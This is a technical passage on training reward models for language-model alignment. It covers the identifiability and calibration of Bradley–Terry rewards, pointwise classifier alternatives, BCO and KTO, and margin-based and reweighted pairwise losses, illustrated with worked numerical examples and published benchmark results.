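The likelihood can also have many maxima. Comparisons between responses to the same prompt leave the rewards for that prompt undetermined up to an added constant. If those comparisons don't link all the responses, each separate group has its own undetermined constant. Suppose annotators compare only A with B and C with D, and prefer A and C 75% of the time. Rewards of 1.1, 0, 1.1 and 0 for A, B, C and D fit these rates, and 1.1, 0, 101.1 and 100 fit them equally well, but the first set puts A above D and the second puts D above A.

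The policy that solves the KL-regularised problem has an implicit reward that is a linear function of the true reward. Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Energy-Based Preference Model Offers Better Offline Alignment than the Bradley-Terry Preference Model* that the DPO loss may have several minimisers, only one of which has this property. In the example above, with λ = 1 and a reference model that gives all four responses equal probability, a policy with probabilities of 0.375, 0.125, 0.375 and 0.125 and another with 0.675, 0.225, 0.075 and 0.025 both minimise the loss, because DPO compares only A with B and C with D.

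Hong and colleagues propose an energy-based preference model whose likelihood always has a unique maximum, and report that it consistently beats DPO on open benchmarks. In their lay summary, they describe the Bradley–Terry model as adequate for training ordinary reward models and limit their criticism to DPO's implicit ones.

### One label per pair

When each pair has one label, we can measure how often choices go against the reward order only across pairs that the network represents similarly. The reward scale therefore depends on which differences between responses the network can detect.

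Suppose annotators prefer the longer response in 60% of pairs. A simple network that detects only length learns a reward gap of 0.41 between the longer and shorter responses in every pair. A better network also detects factual errors. The longer response is accurate in half the pairs, and annotators prefer it in 90% of those and 30% of the rest, so this network learns gaps of 2.20 and −0.85 respectively. A third network memorises every label, and its gaps grow until training stops.

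The first two networks are both calibrated, but the first has much smaller gaps because it models every preference it cannot explain as noise. Calibration alone therefore does not show that a model has recovered the true distances.

### A wrong link function

These calculations assume that the logistic curve correctly links reward gaps to choices. Suppose that one annotator in ten answers at random, as Christiano and colleagues assumed, but the developer fits the plain Bradley–Terry model. Agreement can't exceed 95%, so no fitted gap between two directly compared responses can exceed 2.94. True gaps of 2, 5 and 10 become 1.68, 2.82 and 2.94. Gaussian errors have the opposite effect and stretch large gaps more than small ones. Gaps of 1, 2 and 3, measured in standard deviations of the error difference, become 1.67, 3.76 and 6.61, so the largest is about four times the smallest instead of three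 times.

Bradley–Terry recovers the correct order even with the wrong link function if two conditions hold. The first is strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if annotators tend to prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B or B to C. Fang and colleagues note that this holds for a broad family of models in which choices depend on the difference between two scores. The second condition is that annotators compare every pair equally often. The fitted rewards then make each response's expected total wins equal its actual total, so a response with more wins gets a higher reward. Under strong stochastic transitivity, the better of two responses does at least as well against every opponent, so it gets the higher reward, or an equal one if their records are identical.

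A Bradley–Terry fit can reverse the true order when annotators don't compare all pairs equally often. Let A, B, C and D have true rewards of 2, 1.9, 1 and 0, and let annotators make Gaussian errors whose difference has a standard deviation of 1. They compare only A with C, C with D, and B with D. The fit places A 1.67 above C and C 1.67 above D, so A is 3.34 above D, but it places B 3.52 above D. B overtakes A because fitting a logistic curve to Gaussian errors exaggerates one large gap more than two small ones. The mistake is minor here, since A is only 0.1 better than B.

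Strong stochastic transitivity can itself fail, most obviously when preferences form a cycle. Fang and colleagues cite statistical tests of this condition and a 2026 model by Song and colleagues that leaves the link function unspecified and estimates it from data.

### How well calibrated are reward models?

Researchers usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error. They sort predictions into bins by predicted probability, compute the gap between the average prediction and the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. Most tests of reward models use benchmarks with one accepted answer per comparison. These tests show whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy on the benchmark, but not whether its probabilities match how a population of annotators would split.

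Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, tested models from the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. Each model scored four candidate responses, and the researchers converted each score r into a probability that the response was best by dividing e^r by the sum of e^r over all four. Scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0 give the top response a 61% chance, and doubling the scores raises this to 85% without changing the order. Better-calibrated models tended to be more accurate. The correlation was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and precise instruction-following. Thies and colleagues suggest that in the last two categories a small error can make a whole answer wrong, so confidence is a poorer guide to correctness.

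Models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss can be fairly well calibrated. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares reward models that also estimate their own uncertainty, all trained with versions of this loss, and reports calibration errors below 0.1 on RewardBench for models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. But it chose the training settings partly by requiring an error of at most 0.05 on validation data, so the figures show what careful tuning can achieve rather than typical results. The smaller models mostly predicted probabilities near 50% and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were further from it. *RewardUQ* also attributes the diminishing gains in its combined score from larger models to greater overconfidence.

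The same work shows that regularising the size of rewards can constrain different things. One method penalises the squared weights of the final layer, which limits the gaps between rewards. Another penalises the square of the sum of the two rewards in each pair, so rewards of 51 and 49 incur a large penalty, while 1 and −1 or 100 and −100 incur none. This centres the rewards around zero without limiting the gaps. Centring matters when the spread of several models' scores for the same response is used to measure uncertainty, because models whose rewards differ only by a constant would otherwise increase that spread.

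Papers on other training methods report lower calibration errors, though not in direct comparisons with Bradley–Terry models. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains a model to predict probabilities over ordered quality ratings. The best version of the model had a calibration error of 5.2% on RewardBench, against 26.7% for a baseline built on Qwen-2.5-32B. The test grouped the ratings into bad, normal and good, so it did not measure the calibration of pairwise preference probabilities.

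*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on ordered ratings, then uses half of a benchmark to fit a and b in σ(a · score difference + b), a procedure called Platt scaling. It reports a calibration error of 2.8% on the other half. Platt scaling leaves the scores unchanged, so their order stays the same. The result supports Sun and colleagues' view that training can concentrate on the order, since a developer who needs probabilities can fit the scale afterwards.

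A single multiplier changes all reward gaps in the same proportion, so it can't correct a scale that is too wide on some prompts and too narrow on others. *InfAlign* (2024) gives some reason to expect such differences. It scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data and plotted each score against the response's rank for that prompt. On most prompts the scores departed significantly from the ranks, by amounts that varied between prompts. A correct Bradley–Terry reward could also depart from the ranks, because responses to one prompt may differ more in quality than responses to another. To separate real differences from errors of scale, a developer would need several annotators to label the same pairs on many prompts.

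## Can an ordinary classifier replace the paired likelihood?

If a reward model only has to put responses in the right order, training doesn't need to model the probability of each choice. Sun and colleagues propose a method that drops the pairing altogether:

1. Take a comparison in which the annotator preferred response A to response B.
2. Split it into two separate examples. The prompt with A gets the label 1, and the prompt with B gets the label 0.
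3. Pool the examples from all comparisons and train any binary classifier to predict the label.
4. Use the classifier's logit as the reward. If p is the predicted probability of label 1, the logit is log(p / (1 − p)).

A new response with an 80% chance of label 1 gets a reward of 1.39, and one with a 60% chance gets 0.41. The label records that a response won its comparison, but the training data no longer identify which response it beat.

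Classification is attractive in practice because it works with any off-the-shelf classifier, including gradient-boosted decision trees such as LightGBM. Sun and colleagues treat a neural network as the only viable choice for the Bradley–Terry loss because the same function has to score both responses before the loss compares them. They overstate the difference, since LightGBM also has ranking losses that compare items within a group.

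### A valid bound that guarantees little

Sun and colleagues justify the method with a union bound. Suppose the classifier gives the preferred response a positive logit and the other a negative one. It has then ordered the pair as the annotator did. It can only get the order wrong if it misclassifies at least one of the two, so

order disagreement ≤ error rate on preferred responses + error rate on the others.

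The published formula has agreement where this one has errors. Under that formula, the share of pairs with both responses classified correctly is at most the sum of the two accuracies. This is true, but an upper bound on agreement doesn't show that agreement is high. The version with errors does guarantee high agreement when the errors are small.

The bound is weak, however, even under ideal conditions. Suppose a prompt has many possible responses, annotators never make mistakes, and each comparison pairs two responses at random. A response that is better than 70% of the others wins 70% of its comparisons. The best possible classifier predicts a win for responses above the median and a loss for those below it, so it is wrong about this response 30% of the time. Averaged over all responses, it is wrong on a quarter of examples. Adding the error rates for the two responses in a pair gives a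 bound of one half, which is no better than guessing. Yet the classifier's logits rise with quality, so they order every pair correctly.

The bound is loose because it requires the two logits to lie on opposite sides of zero. In half of all random pairs, both responses are on the same side of the median. The classifier then misclassifies one of them but can still score the better one higher. Noisy annotators make the bound worse, because they pull every response's win rate towards one half. The bound becomes informative only if the developer builds pairs from clearly good and clearly bad responses, which a single threshold can separate.

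### The score is an average win rate

The method works for a different reason. A classifier trained with the usual cross-entropy loss does best when its predicted probability for each response equals the share of comparisons that the response wins. This share is its average win rate, also known as the Borda score. If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model and response i meets opponents j drawn from some pool, then

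P(i wins) = E_j[ σ(r(i) − r(j)) ].

Every term in this average rises with r(i), so if all responses face the same pool, a better response has a higher average win rate and a higher logit. This holds even without the logistic curve, as long as the better of two responses does at least as well against every opponent and strictly better against some.

Sun and colleagues also relate the classifier's logit, s(i), to the Bradley–Terry reward. Let u = e^r, so that response i beats response j with probability u(i) / (u(i) + u(j)). As a function of u(j), this probability is convex: it falls as the opponent gets stronger, but by less and less. Jensen's inequality states that the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average, so

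P(i wins) ≥ u(i) / (u(i) + E[u(j)]).

The odds of winning are therefore at least u(i) / E[u(j)]. Taking logarithms gives

s(i) ≥ r(i) − log E[e^(r(j))].

The last term is the same for every response compared against the same pool of opponents. For example, if the rewards are 2, 1 and 0, opponents are drawn uniformly from all three, and a response compared with itself counts as half a win, the term is 1.31.

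| True reward | Average win rate | Classifier's logit | Lower bound from Jensen's inequality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | −0.31 |
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.87 | −1.31 |

The order of the scores follows because the average win rate rises with the reward. The inequality holds in every row, but it only gives a lower bound on each score, which isn't enough to establish their order.

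The logits also differ from the rewards in scale. Here, neighbouring logits are 0.87 apart, while the rewards are 1 apart, and this mismatch grows as the rewards spread out. With true rewards of 20, 10 and 0, the logits are only 1.61, 0 and −1.61, because the top response wins almost every comparison except the one with itself.

### When responses face different opponents

The method can fail when responses face different opponents. Suppose one prompt has two responses with true rewards of 0 and 2, another has two with true rewards of 3 and 5, and annotators only compare responses to the same prompt. The response with reward 2 wins 88% of its comparisons because it only faces the one with reward 0, while the response with reward 3 wins 12% because it only faces the one with reward 5. A classifier flexible enough to learn these rates gives the response with reward 2 a logit of 2 and the response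 with reward 3 a logit of −2.

Paired training on the same data doesn't identify the offset between the prompts either. However, the Bradley–Terry loss is the same for every offset, so what the network has learned about quality in general may produce a reasonable one. Cross-entropy on single responses instead pushes the network towards a particular wrong offset, which centres every prompt's scores near zero. Both methods still order the responses within each prompt correctly, so best-of-N is unaffected.

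If annotators also compare the response with reward 2 to the one with reward 3, as often as they compare the other two pairs, that single link between the prompts is enough for a Bradley–Terry fit to recover all four rewards up to a constant. The classifier still ranks the 2 above the 3, because the 2's other opponent is weak and the 3's is strong. It gets the order right when each response's opponents are drawn from all four responses.

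| Who meets whom | Logit for reward 0 | Reward 2 | Reward 3 | Reward 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only responses to the same prompt | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |
| The same, plus 2 against 3 | −2 | 0.30 | −0.30 | 2 |
| Opponents drawn from all four | −1.60 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 1.60 |

The same problem can arise within a prompt, where it does affect best-of-N. A developer might merge a dataset that compares an old language model's answers with each other and one that does the same for a new model's answers. The new model's worst answers would then have lower win rates than the old model's best answers, even if they are better. A few comparisons between the two models' answers would correct a Bradley–Terry fit but not necessarily the classifier.

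Pairing also has a statistical advantage. Taking the difference between two rewards cancels any prompt effect that the responses share, whereas a pointwise classifier has to estimate from the text how strong the typical opponent was. Suppose a simple classifier uses a measure of each response's quality but has no information about the prompt. When it is fitted to the same-prompt comparisons in the example, its logit rises by about 0.53 for each unit of reward, compared with exactly 1 for a paired model with the same information. The classifier still ranks responses correctly, even across prompts, but its signal is only about half as strong, so label noise can more easily obscure it.

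### Comparing responses to different prompts

If annotators compare responses drawn at random from the whole dataset, every response faces the same opponents. The classifier's scores then have the right order across prompts, and the paired loss gets the links it needs. Annotators should also get more of these comparisons right. Sun and colleagues state this as a theorem about ξ, the annotators' accuracy at a given reward gap. If y and y′ are two responses to prompt x, and z is a response to another prompt w, then

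E[ ξ(|r(x, y) − r(x, y′)|) ] ≤ E[ ξ(|r(x, y) − r(w, z)|) ].

The theorem has three assumptions:

- The prompts are independent draws from the same source.
- The rewards of responses to each prompt have the same symmetric, single-peaked distribution, except that its centre and spread may vary from prompt to prompt.
- Annotator accuracy ξ depends only on the reward gap, and it is increasing, differentiable and concave, so each further increase in the gap adds less accuracy.

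One step of the proof treats the difference between two draws as having the same shape as a single draw, but wider. This is exact only for Gaussian rewards. The difference between two uniform draws, for example, has a triangular distribution.

The theorem is still true, and it doesn't need the second assumption. For a window of fixed width at any position on the reward scale, let p and q be the probabilities that a response to the first prompt and a response to the second fall inside it. Two responses to the same prompt both fall inside with probability p² or q², depending on the prompt. Two responses to different prompts do so with probability pq, which is never more than the average of p² and q². Same-prompt pairs are therefore close together at least as often, whatever the distributions. For any annotator who meets the third assumption, the error rate 1 − ξ is a constant plus a weighted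 total of these probabilities of both responses falling inside, taken over windows of different positions and widths, so it is at least as high for same-prompt pairs on average.

Concavity matters. Suppose annotators guess at random when two responses differ in value by 1.5 or less, and always choose the better one when they differ by more. One prompt has responses worth 0 or 2, and another has only responses worth 1. Some pairs from the first prompt differ by 2, so annotators label them correctly, but every pair across the two prompts differs by 1, so its label is random.

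The third assumption also implies that comparing across prompts is no harder than comparing within one when the gap is the same, which is doubtful for human annotators. Choosing between two poems on the same subject is a more natural task than choosing between a poem and a repaired piece of code, and annotators may disagree about what the second comparison means. The theorem's benefit is more accurate labels, so it disappears if annotators lose more accuracy from the unfamiliar task than they gain from the wider gap.

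### Over 12,000 simulated training runs

Sun and colleagues tested both ideas in more than 12,000 runs with simulated annotators. Their six base models were Gemma 2B, Gemma 7B, LLaMA3 8B and a version of each that they had fine-tuned on GPT-4's answers. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets, each with about 42,000 training prompts and 2,300 test prompts. They took the true rewards from a publicly available reference reward model.

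The researchers compared three reward models: a three-layer neural network trained with the Bradley–Terry loss, the same network trained as a classifier, and a LightGBM classifier. Each received a fixed embedding that Gemma 2B had computed from the prompt and response. For every test prompt, the base model generated 500 responses, the trained reward model picked one, and the reference model scored it. The researchers measured the improvement in reference reward over the base model, averaged over five random seeds.

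The classifiers generally did better than the Bradley–Terry model on both datasets. With 40,000 labels and error rates from 5% to 38%, the Bradley–Terry model did better when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less performance as errors increased. The classifiers were consistently ahead when the number of labels varied from 5,000 to 40,000 at a fixed level of annotator care. They also did better overall on two other datasets, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback.

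In an informal account of the work, Sun, Shen and Ton describe the classifier more modestly, as comparable to the Bradley–Terry model in most experiments, which is the safer reading. The comparison between the two neural networks is the fair test of the objectives, because LightGBM differs in both model type and loss. All runs used a single untuned configuration for each model type, which may suit one loss better than the other because their gradients differ in size.

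The classifiers' advantage under noise is also surprising, because the simulated annotators followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. With enough data and a flexible enough network, fitting the correct model by maximum likelihood should be hard to beat. The advantage must therefore come from how the methods behave with limited data or from the training settings. The pointwise loss may limit overfitting. The paired loss constrains only the difference between two scores, whereas the pointwise loss also ties each score to a fixed threshold, which may discourage extreme scores. Best-of-500 is especially sensitive to such scores because a single badly overrated response can win. The experiments don't separate this explanation from the effect of the settings.

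With 40,000 labels and moderately careful annotators, comparisons across prompts beat comparisons within prompts for all three reward models. To find out why, Sun and colleagues had the reference model rank ten responses to each prompt and built two artificial datasets. One paired the two middle-ranked responses, and the other paired the best with the worst.

With pairs of middle-ranked responses, same-prompt training often produced reward models that did not improve on the base model, and cross-prompt comparisons helped substantially. Cross-prompt comparisons helped less with pairs of the best and worst responses, but did no evident harm.

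Sun and colleagues also report that randomly drawn pairs have average reward gaps similar to those of the middle-ranked pairs, and infer that real datasets have the same problem. That similarity is hard to reconcile with their Gaussian example. If the rewards for a prompt were normally distributed, two random responses would differ by 1.13 standard deviations on average, the middle two of ten by only 0.25, and the best and worst of ten by 3.08. Perhaps the random and middle-ranked gaps are similar only compared with the gap between the best and worst. The finding that random pairs benefit from cross-prompt comparisons doesn't depend on this inference.

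The experiments have four main limitations:

- The simulated annotators judged cross-prompt pairs as easily as same-prompt pairs with the same gap, so the runs couldn't detect the difficulty that people might have with such comparisons.
- The annotators' errors followed the logistic curve, so the runs don't show how either method copes with annotators who depart from it.
- Developers normally train the whole language model that underlies a reward model, while these runs trained a small network or a set of decision trees on fixed embeddings. The losses could compare differently when training can also change the embeddings.
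- No run trained a policy. Sun and colleagues considered PPO too expensive for so many settings, so the results apply only to best-of-N, which ignores the scale of the rewards.

Later overviews, including the book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), still present the paired loss as the standard choice. Research on training language models directly from good and bad examples provides more evidence about splitting pairs.

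### Training a language model on single labelled responses

Many products collect a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single response instead of a choice between two. Binary classifier optimisation (BCO) and Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO) use such labels to train the language model itself. Like DPO, they use the implicit reward λ · log(π/π_ref), written g below. Researchers can split preference pairs into single examples to compare these methods with DPO on the same data.

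Jung, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*, prove that the pointwise cross-entropy is always larger than the paired logistic loss. For a preferred response with score a and a rejected one with score b,

−log σ(a − b) < −log σ(a) − log(1 − σ(b)).

The left side of the inequality is log(1 + e^(b − a)). The right side is log((1 + e^(−a))(1 + e^b)), which expands to the same expression with e^(−a) + e^b added inside the logarithm. These extra terms are always positive, so the inequality holds for any two scores, including those from Sun and colleagues' classifier. Minimising the pointwise loss therefore lowers an upper bound on the paired loss.

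But when pairs are random, this ceiling is as uninformative as the union bound. With many responses and error-free labels, the lowest possible cross-entropy averages 0.5 per example, or 1 per pair, which is higher than the paired loss of 0.69 for a model that gives every response the same score.

Jung and colleagues tighten the bound by subtracting a constant δ from both scores. The best choice for a single pair is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. The right side becomes −2 · log σ((a − b)/2), which depends only on the difference between the scores. Giving a classifier its own offset for every pair therefore produces a paired logistic loss at half the scale, so what pairing adds is a separate threshold for each comparison.

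BCO trains on unpaired examples, so it uses one threshold for the whole dataset, halfway between the average implicit rewards of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down examples. An ordinary reward model can learn such a threshold through a constant in its final layer, but an implicit reward has no free constant because the language model's probabilities must sum to 1.

A single threshold leaves a problem similar to that of unequal opponents. If a chatbot writes well but codes badly, its thumbs-up examples are mostly writing and its thumbs-down examples mostly code, and a classifier can reduce its loss by rating all code as bad. Jung and colleagues therefore train a small second classifier to predict from the prompt alone whether the feedback was positive. They multiply the loss on each thumbs-down example by the predicted odds of a thumbs-up for that prompt, so bad answers count for more when answers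 to the prompt are usually praised.

In one test, preferred responses came mainly from one group of tasks and rejected responses mainly from another. When only a quarter of the data came from prompts with both kinds of response, KTO and unweighted BCO did worse than the starting model on the tasks that supplied mostly rejected responses. Weighted BCO improved on the starting model throughout.

On two ordinary preference datasets, where each prompt has one good and one bad response, plain cross-entropy did worse than DPO according to a GPT-4 judge. With the threshold δ added, cross-entropy was roughly level with DPO and beat it in two of the four combinations of model and dataset. Pointwise training can therefore match paired training on the same data, but here it needed a correction.

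KTO replaces the cross-entropy with a loss that levels off in both directions. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, derive it from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gains and losses relative to a reference point. With equal weights on good and bad examples, the loss is

1 − σ(g − z) for a desirable response, and 1 − σ(z − g) for an undesirable one.

The reference point z is λ times an estimate of the KL divergence between the current model and the reference model. If training raises the reward of good examples through a crude change to the whole model, z rises too and the loss barely improves. *Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) applies the same loss to diffusion language models.

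Ethayarajh and colleagues split n preference pairs into 2n examples and compared KTO with DPO on models from about 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. After supervised fine-tuning, the two methods performed similarly. Without it, KTO did better on all three Llama models, significantly so at 7 and 30 billion parameters, and the methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models. KTO also matched DPO on a Llama model after they discarded up to 90% of the desirable examples and gave the rest more weight, so that most undesirable examples were no longer paired with a desirable one.

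The largest differences were on reasoning benchmarks. Every method in the table starts from the same 7-billion-parameter model. GSM8K contains school mathematics problems, and BIG-Bench Hard contains difficult reasoning tasks.

| Training | GSM8K | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0% | 46.3% |
| DPO | 40.0% | 44.1% |
| KTO | 53.5% | 52.6% |
| KTO with one response from each pair | 50.0% | 49.9% |
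| KTO with a log-sigmoid in place of the sigmoid | 42.5% | 43.2% |

The last row is the most relevant to Sun and colleagues' method, because restoring the logarithm turns KTO into cross-entropy classification with a threshold at z. This variant's results are close to DPO's. Most of KTO's advantage here therefore comes from the shape of its loss, and splitting the pairs makes little difference. This agrees with what Jung and colleagues found for cross-entropy with a threshold.

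The two groups disagree about how well KTO works. On Anthropic's data, Jung and colleagues found that it achieved only about half of DPO's improvement. They used a learning rate of 1e-6 for every method, while Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend 5e-6 for KTO. This difference may explain part of the gap.

KTO's loss also responds differently to examples that contradict the model. Under the Bradley–Terry loss, each pair affects training in proportion to 1 − σ(r_preferred − r_other). This weight is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and approaches 1 as the model puts the pair further in the wrong order, although *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* describes it as largest when the scores are similar. A mislabelled pair that the model orders the other way by a gap of 5 has a weight of 0.993. In KTO, an example 5 units on the wrong side of the reference point has a weight of 0.007, compared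 with 0.25 at the reference point. Mistaken labels therefore have little effect on KTO training once the model is confident, but Ethayarajh and colleagues warn that the same may be true of correct examples that are hard to learn. If Sun and colleagues' classifiers use ordinary cross-entropy, this effect can't explain their robustness, because the cross-entropy weight also approaches 1 when the model confidently contradicts a label.

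The flattening also affects which order KTO can recover. Hold z fixed, and suppose a response receives the desirable label with probability p. Its expected loss is

p − (2p − 1) · σ(g − z).

If p is above one half, KTO's loss keeps falling as g grows, whether p is 0.6 or 0.9. Without a limit on training, KTO would push the rewards for both responses towards infinity and no longer distinguish between them. Cross-entropy has a different finite optimum for each, at logits of 0.41 and 2.20. The ordinary classification loss therefore recovers the full order of average win rates, while KTO relies on its moving reference point and early stopping to distinguish between good responses.

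## Do margins and other pairwise losses improve the order?

A developer can also keep the pairs and change only the curve that turns each one into a loss. The losses in this family all depend on the gap

z = r_preferred − r_other,

which is positive when the model orders the pair as the annotator did. The slope of the loss determines how hard training pushes the two scores apart. The table shows this push for a pair that the model orders correctly by a gap of 3, a pair it scores as a tie, and a pair it orders against the label by a gap of 3.

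| Loss | Formula | Push at z = 3 | Push at z = 0 | Push at z = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | log(1 + e^(−z)) | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Hinge, with m = 1 | max(0, m − z) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Exponential | e^(−z) | 0.05 | 1 | 20.1 |
| Squared, with m = 1 | (z − m)² | −4 | 2 | 8 |
| Focal, with γ = 2 | −(1 − σ(z))^γ · log σ(z) | 0.0003 | 0.30 | 1.13 |

The learning rate scales every entry in a row equally, so only comparisons within a row matter. The logistic loss keeps slightly widening the gap on correctly ordered pairs, while the hinge loss stops once the gap reaches the margin m. The squared loss shrinks a gap of 3 towards m. Azar and colleagues used a squared loss in identity preference optimisation (IPO), their alternative to DPO, so that even unanimous labels lead to a finite gap.

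Lin and colleagues introduced focal loss in 2017 for detecting objects in images, where it stops the many easy background examples from dominating training. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, tried it on reward models. If p = σ(z), its push is

(1 − p)^γ · (1 − p − γ · p · log p),

compared with 1 − p for the logistic loss. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (2025), which analyses the same formula for fine-tuning, concludes that it shifts training towards examples that the model considers improbable.

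Once the model has learned the right order, those examples include the annotators' mistakes. Suppose the model orders every pair correctly with a reward gap of 3 and 10% of the labels are wrong. The mislabelled pairs then supply 69% of the total push under the logistic loss and 99.7% under the focal loss. Under the exponential loss, a single mislabelled pair pushes as hard as 403 correctly labelled ones, compared with 20 under the logistic loss.

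### When labels never conflict

On clean data, several of these losses eventually produce the same order. Take a linear model, whose reward is a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. The order of all responses depends only on the direction of the weight vector, because lengthening the vector multiplies every reward difference by the same factor. If some direction orders every training pair as the annotators did, no finite weights minimize the logistic loss, and the weights keep growing during training.

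Under the logistic loss, as the gaps grow, each pair's gradient shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−z), where z is the pair's gap, so the pairs with the smallest gaps soon contribute almost all of the total gradient. The weights turn towards the direction that makes the smallest gap as large as possible for a vector of a given length. A hinge loss with a very small penalty on the weights has its minimum in the same direction, at the shortest vector that gives every pair a gap of at least m. Soudry and colleagues proved the logistic result in 2018, and it also covers the exponential loss. The squared loss, by contrast, also penalises gaps above m, so every pair affects the direction.

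But the logistic loss approaches this direction very slowly. Suppose one training pair differs only by 1 unit in the first feature, another differs only by 2 units in the second, and the preferred response has the higher value in each pair. The hinge solution gives the first feature twice the weight of the second. Gradient descent on the summed logistic loss, starting from zero with a learning rate of 1, reaches a ratio of about 1.5 after 100 steps and 1.8 after a million. If a new response leads another by 1 unit in the first feature and trails it by 1.7 units in the second, the hinge model ranks it higher. The logistic model ranks it lower after 100 steps and higher after a million.

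Reward models train for much less time than that. Liu and colleagues made two passes over about 80,000 pairs in batches of 128, which is roughly 1,300 updates. So in practice, the losses can produce different orders because training is short, labels conflict, or both.

### Fixed margins

A fixed margin sets the same target gap for every pair, so it contains no information about any particular pair. In the hinge loss, it mostly sets the scale of the rewards. If the margin m is raised from 1 to 10 and every score is multiplied by 10, the loss also grows by a factor of 10 and the order stays the same.

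Adding a fixed margin m to the logistic loss changes it to −log σ(z − m), which widens the reward gaps unevenly. With m = 1, the best gap goes from 0.41 to 0.73 for a pair that splits annotators 60/40, from 1.10 to 1.78 for a 75/25 split, and from 2.20 to 3.10 for a 90/10 split. The majority's choice stays ahead in each case, but the scale changes, so applying σ to the reward gap no longer gives the annotators' probabilities.

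A developer can also vary the margin from pair to pair without collecting expensive new labels. *Towards Understanding the Influence of Reward Margin on Preference Model Performance* (2024) sets the margin from the confidence of the reward scores and reports better accuracy. Since annotators still provide only binary choices, any improvement must come from how the margin changes each pair's influence on training.

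### Margins from graded ratings

Annotators can supply new information by grading how much better the preferred response is. They might almost always choose an answer without a spelling mistake but mark it only "slightly better", and binary choices don't record how small the difference is. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with grades from 1 to 5. If the preferred response gets a 5 and the other a 2, the loss is −log σ(z − m) with a margin of m = 3.

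The grades do not determine how many units of reward one step in grade corresponds to, so *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) writes the margin with an adjustable coefficient when describing the reward models behind Llama 2-Chat and UltraRM.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2-Preference*, put the grade outside the logarithm instead:

loss = −m · log σ(z).

Scaling the loss this way is equivalent to repeating a pair m times in the data. The next table compares the two methods for a "slightly better" pair, with m = 1, and a "much better" pair, with m = 3.

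| Gap z | Push with margin, slightly better | Push with margin, much better | Push with scaling, slightly better | Push with scaling, much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 2.86 |
| 0 | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 1.50 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.14 |

When the model has a pair in the wrong order, the margin produces almost the same gradient for a slight preference as for a strong one. It has the most effect on pairs already in the right order, where it widens the gap. Scaling the loss triples the gradient at every gap, including negative ones. A margin should therefore mainly change the scale of the rewards, while scaling the loss should have more influence on the order.

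Scaling can reverse the majority's preference. If 60% of annotators find A slightly better than B and 40% find B much better than A, the weighted votes are 0.6 for A and 1.2 for B, and the scaled loss puts B ahead by 0.69. The margin loss still puts A ahead by about 0.4.

### What the grades added in practice

Meta tested the margin on the helpfulness reward model for *Llama 2* (2023), comparing two margin sizes with a baseline that had none. The margin improved accuracy on pairs whose responses differed clearly in quality, and the larger margin improved it further, so the order improved most on the easiest comparisons. The margin also pushed the scores towards two extremes, more strongly when it was larger, which greatly changed their scale. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the improvements diminished after scaling.

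Wang and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison. For each pair of responses, three to five annotators chose the better one and rated the difference on a scale from "slightly better" to "much better". The researchers averaged the three most similar judgements and removed pairs on which annotators disagreed widely or had no clear preference on average, leaving 7,118 pairs. They trained Llama 3.1 70B with each loss and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 comparisons covering chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning.

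The plain and margin losses both scored 91.5%, and the scaled loss scored 92.7%. Wang and colleagues attribute the higher score to better use of the grades. The scaled loss did better than the plain loss on harder chat (83.5% vs. 80.3%) but worse on reasoning (96.0% vs. 97.9%). For a score near 92% on a benchmark of this size, the standard error from sampling alone is about half a point.

Two later papers include similar comparisons on smaller models. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *When Distance Distracts*, trained models on 80,000 pairs from Unified-Feedback, a collection of public preference datasets. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, report baselines trained on 400,000 and 40,000 pairs from the same collection. The figures are RewardBench averages in per cent.

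| Comparison | Plain | Rating margin | Scaled by rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, Llama 3.1 70B | 91.5 | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Wang and colleagues, same model after training on ratings | 92.7 | 93.0 | 93.7 |
| Xie and colleagues, Gemma 2B | 72.3 | 71.2 | 72.5 |
| Xie and colleagues, Llama 3.2 3B | 75.2 | 74.2 | 74.8 |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 400,000 pairs | 68.2 | 70.2 | – |
| Zhang and colleagues, Gemma 2B, 40,000 pairs | 64.2 | 66.1 | – |

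The margin lowered the score by about a point in Xie and colleagues' runs and raised it by about two points in Zhang and colleagues' table, although both used the same base model and data source. Xie and colleagues suggest that the margin overfits noisy grades. They also tuned their baselines' learning rates extensively, and their plain Bradley–Terry model scored higher on 80,000 pairs than either of Zhang and colleagues' baselines did on 400,000, so tuning may matter more than the margin.

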